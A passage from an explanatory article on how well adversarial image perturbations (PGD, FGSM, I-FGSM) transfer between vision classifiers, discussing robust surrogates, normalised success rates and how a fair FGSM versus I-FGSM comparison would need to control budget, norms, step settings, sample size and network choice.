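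The same caution applies to the 78.5% that PGD achieved from the robust Swin-B. The researchers cite it as a sign that the usual test can overstate transfer, because changing only the surrogate let plain PGD beat every specialised attack computed on the ResNet-50. It could equally mean that robust surrogates lead attacks to features that other networks share. One of the four targets was an ordinary Swin-B, which has the same architecture as the surrogate, and without it the average falls to 72.8%.

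Every attack had a low success rate in the third condition. Between an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 at ε = 4, PGD succeeded 0.4% of the time in one direction and 5.6% in the other, and no attack exceeded 6.4% in either direction. Sharing an architecture therefore doesn't make two networks similar enough for attacks to transfer.

For robust targets, the researchers also divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of the same attack with white-box access to the target. This distinguishes poor transfer from a target that is hard to fool even with white-box access. PGD examples made on the robust Swin-B fooled a robust vision transformer on 13.6% of images and a robust ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, on 2.2%. White-box PGD fooled the same targets on 42.0% and 14.2% of images. Transfer therefore reached 32% of the white-box rate for the first target and 15% for the second, a roughly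 twofold difference, compared with sixfold for the raw transfer rates.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

None of these stricter tests included FGSM, so the single-step advantage has not been tested under their conditions. Such a test should first vary the budget ε, including ε = 4, because the straight-line approximation behind FGSM improves as ε shrinks. With a small enough budget, FGSM and I-FGSM would produce nearly the same perturbation, and any difference in transfer should vanish. If a clear difference remained at ε = 4, large distortion could not be the main reason for it.

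The two perturbations should also have the same L2 norm, since FGSM usually produces a larger norm under the same pixel limit. One way to match the norms is to take the sign of each pixel's final change under I-FGSM and move the pixel by the full budget in that direction. Apart from the few pixels that are unchanged or reach the limits of brightness, the two perturbations would then have the same norm and differ only in their signs. The experimenter should also report results for unmodified I-FGSM, because a real attacker would use it.

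Experiments need to vary step size and number of steps separately, which setting α = ε/T prevents. For example, a grid of 5, 10, 50 and 100 steps with step sizes from 1 to 5 would show which settings favor each attack. The experimenter should choose the best setting without using the final target networks. Gubri and colleagues chose the epoch for early stopping using a separate set of images and target networks. If an attack averages several gradients per step, the comparison should also hold the total number of gradients constant.

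The simplest measure of success is the unfiltered target error on images that every network classifies correctly when clean. Experimenters should report white-box success with it. Any filtered rate should cover only images on which both attacks fooled the surrogate, so that FGSM doesn't benefit from an easier set. Sample size matters more at small perturbation budgets. With 500 images, a 5% success rate has a standard error of about 1 point, as large as many of the differences at ε = 4. Running both attacks on the same images helps, because experimenters can then count the cases where only one succeeds.

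The choice of networks may matter most. FGSM transfers better from VGG surrogates, I-FGSM transfers better between closely related DenseNets, and swapping the surrogate and target can reverse the result. A fair test would use every network as both surrogate and target, include ordinary and adversarially trained versions, and train each surrogate more than once, since the stage and method of training can change transfer by tens of points.

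A comparison should also name the exact trained weights. Wang and colleagues and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* both generated MEF adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 at ε = 16, with code from the same library, and tested them on a Swin transformer. One reports 88.3% success and the other 43.8%.
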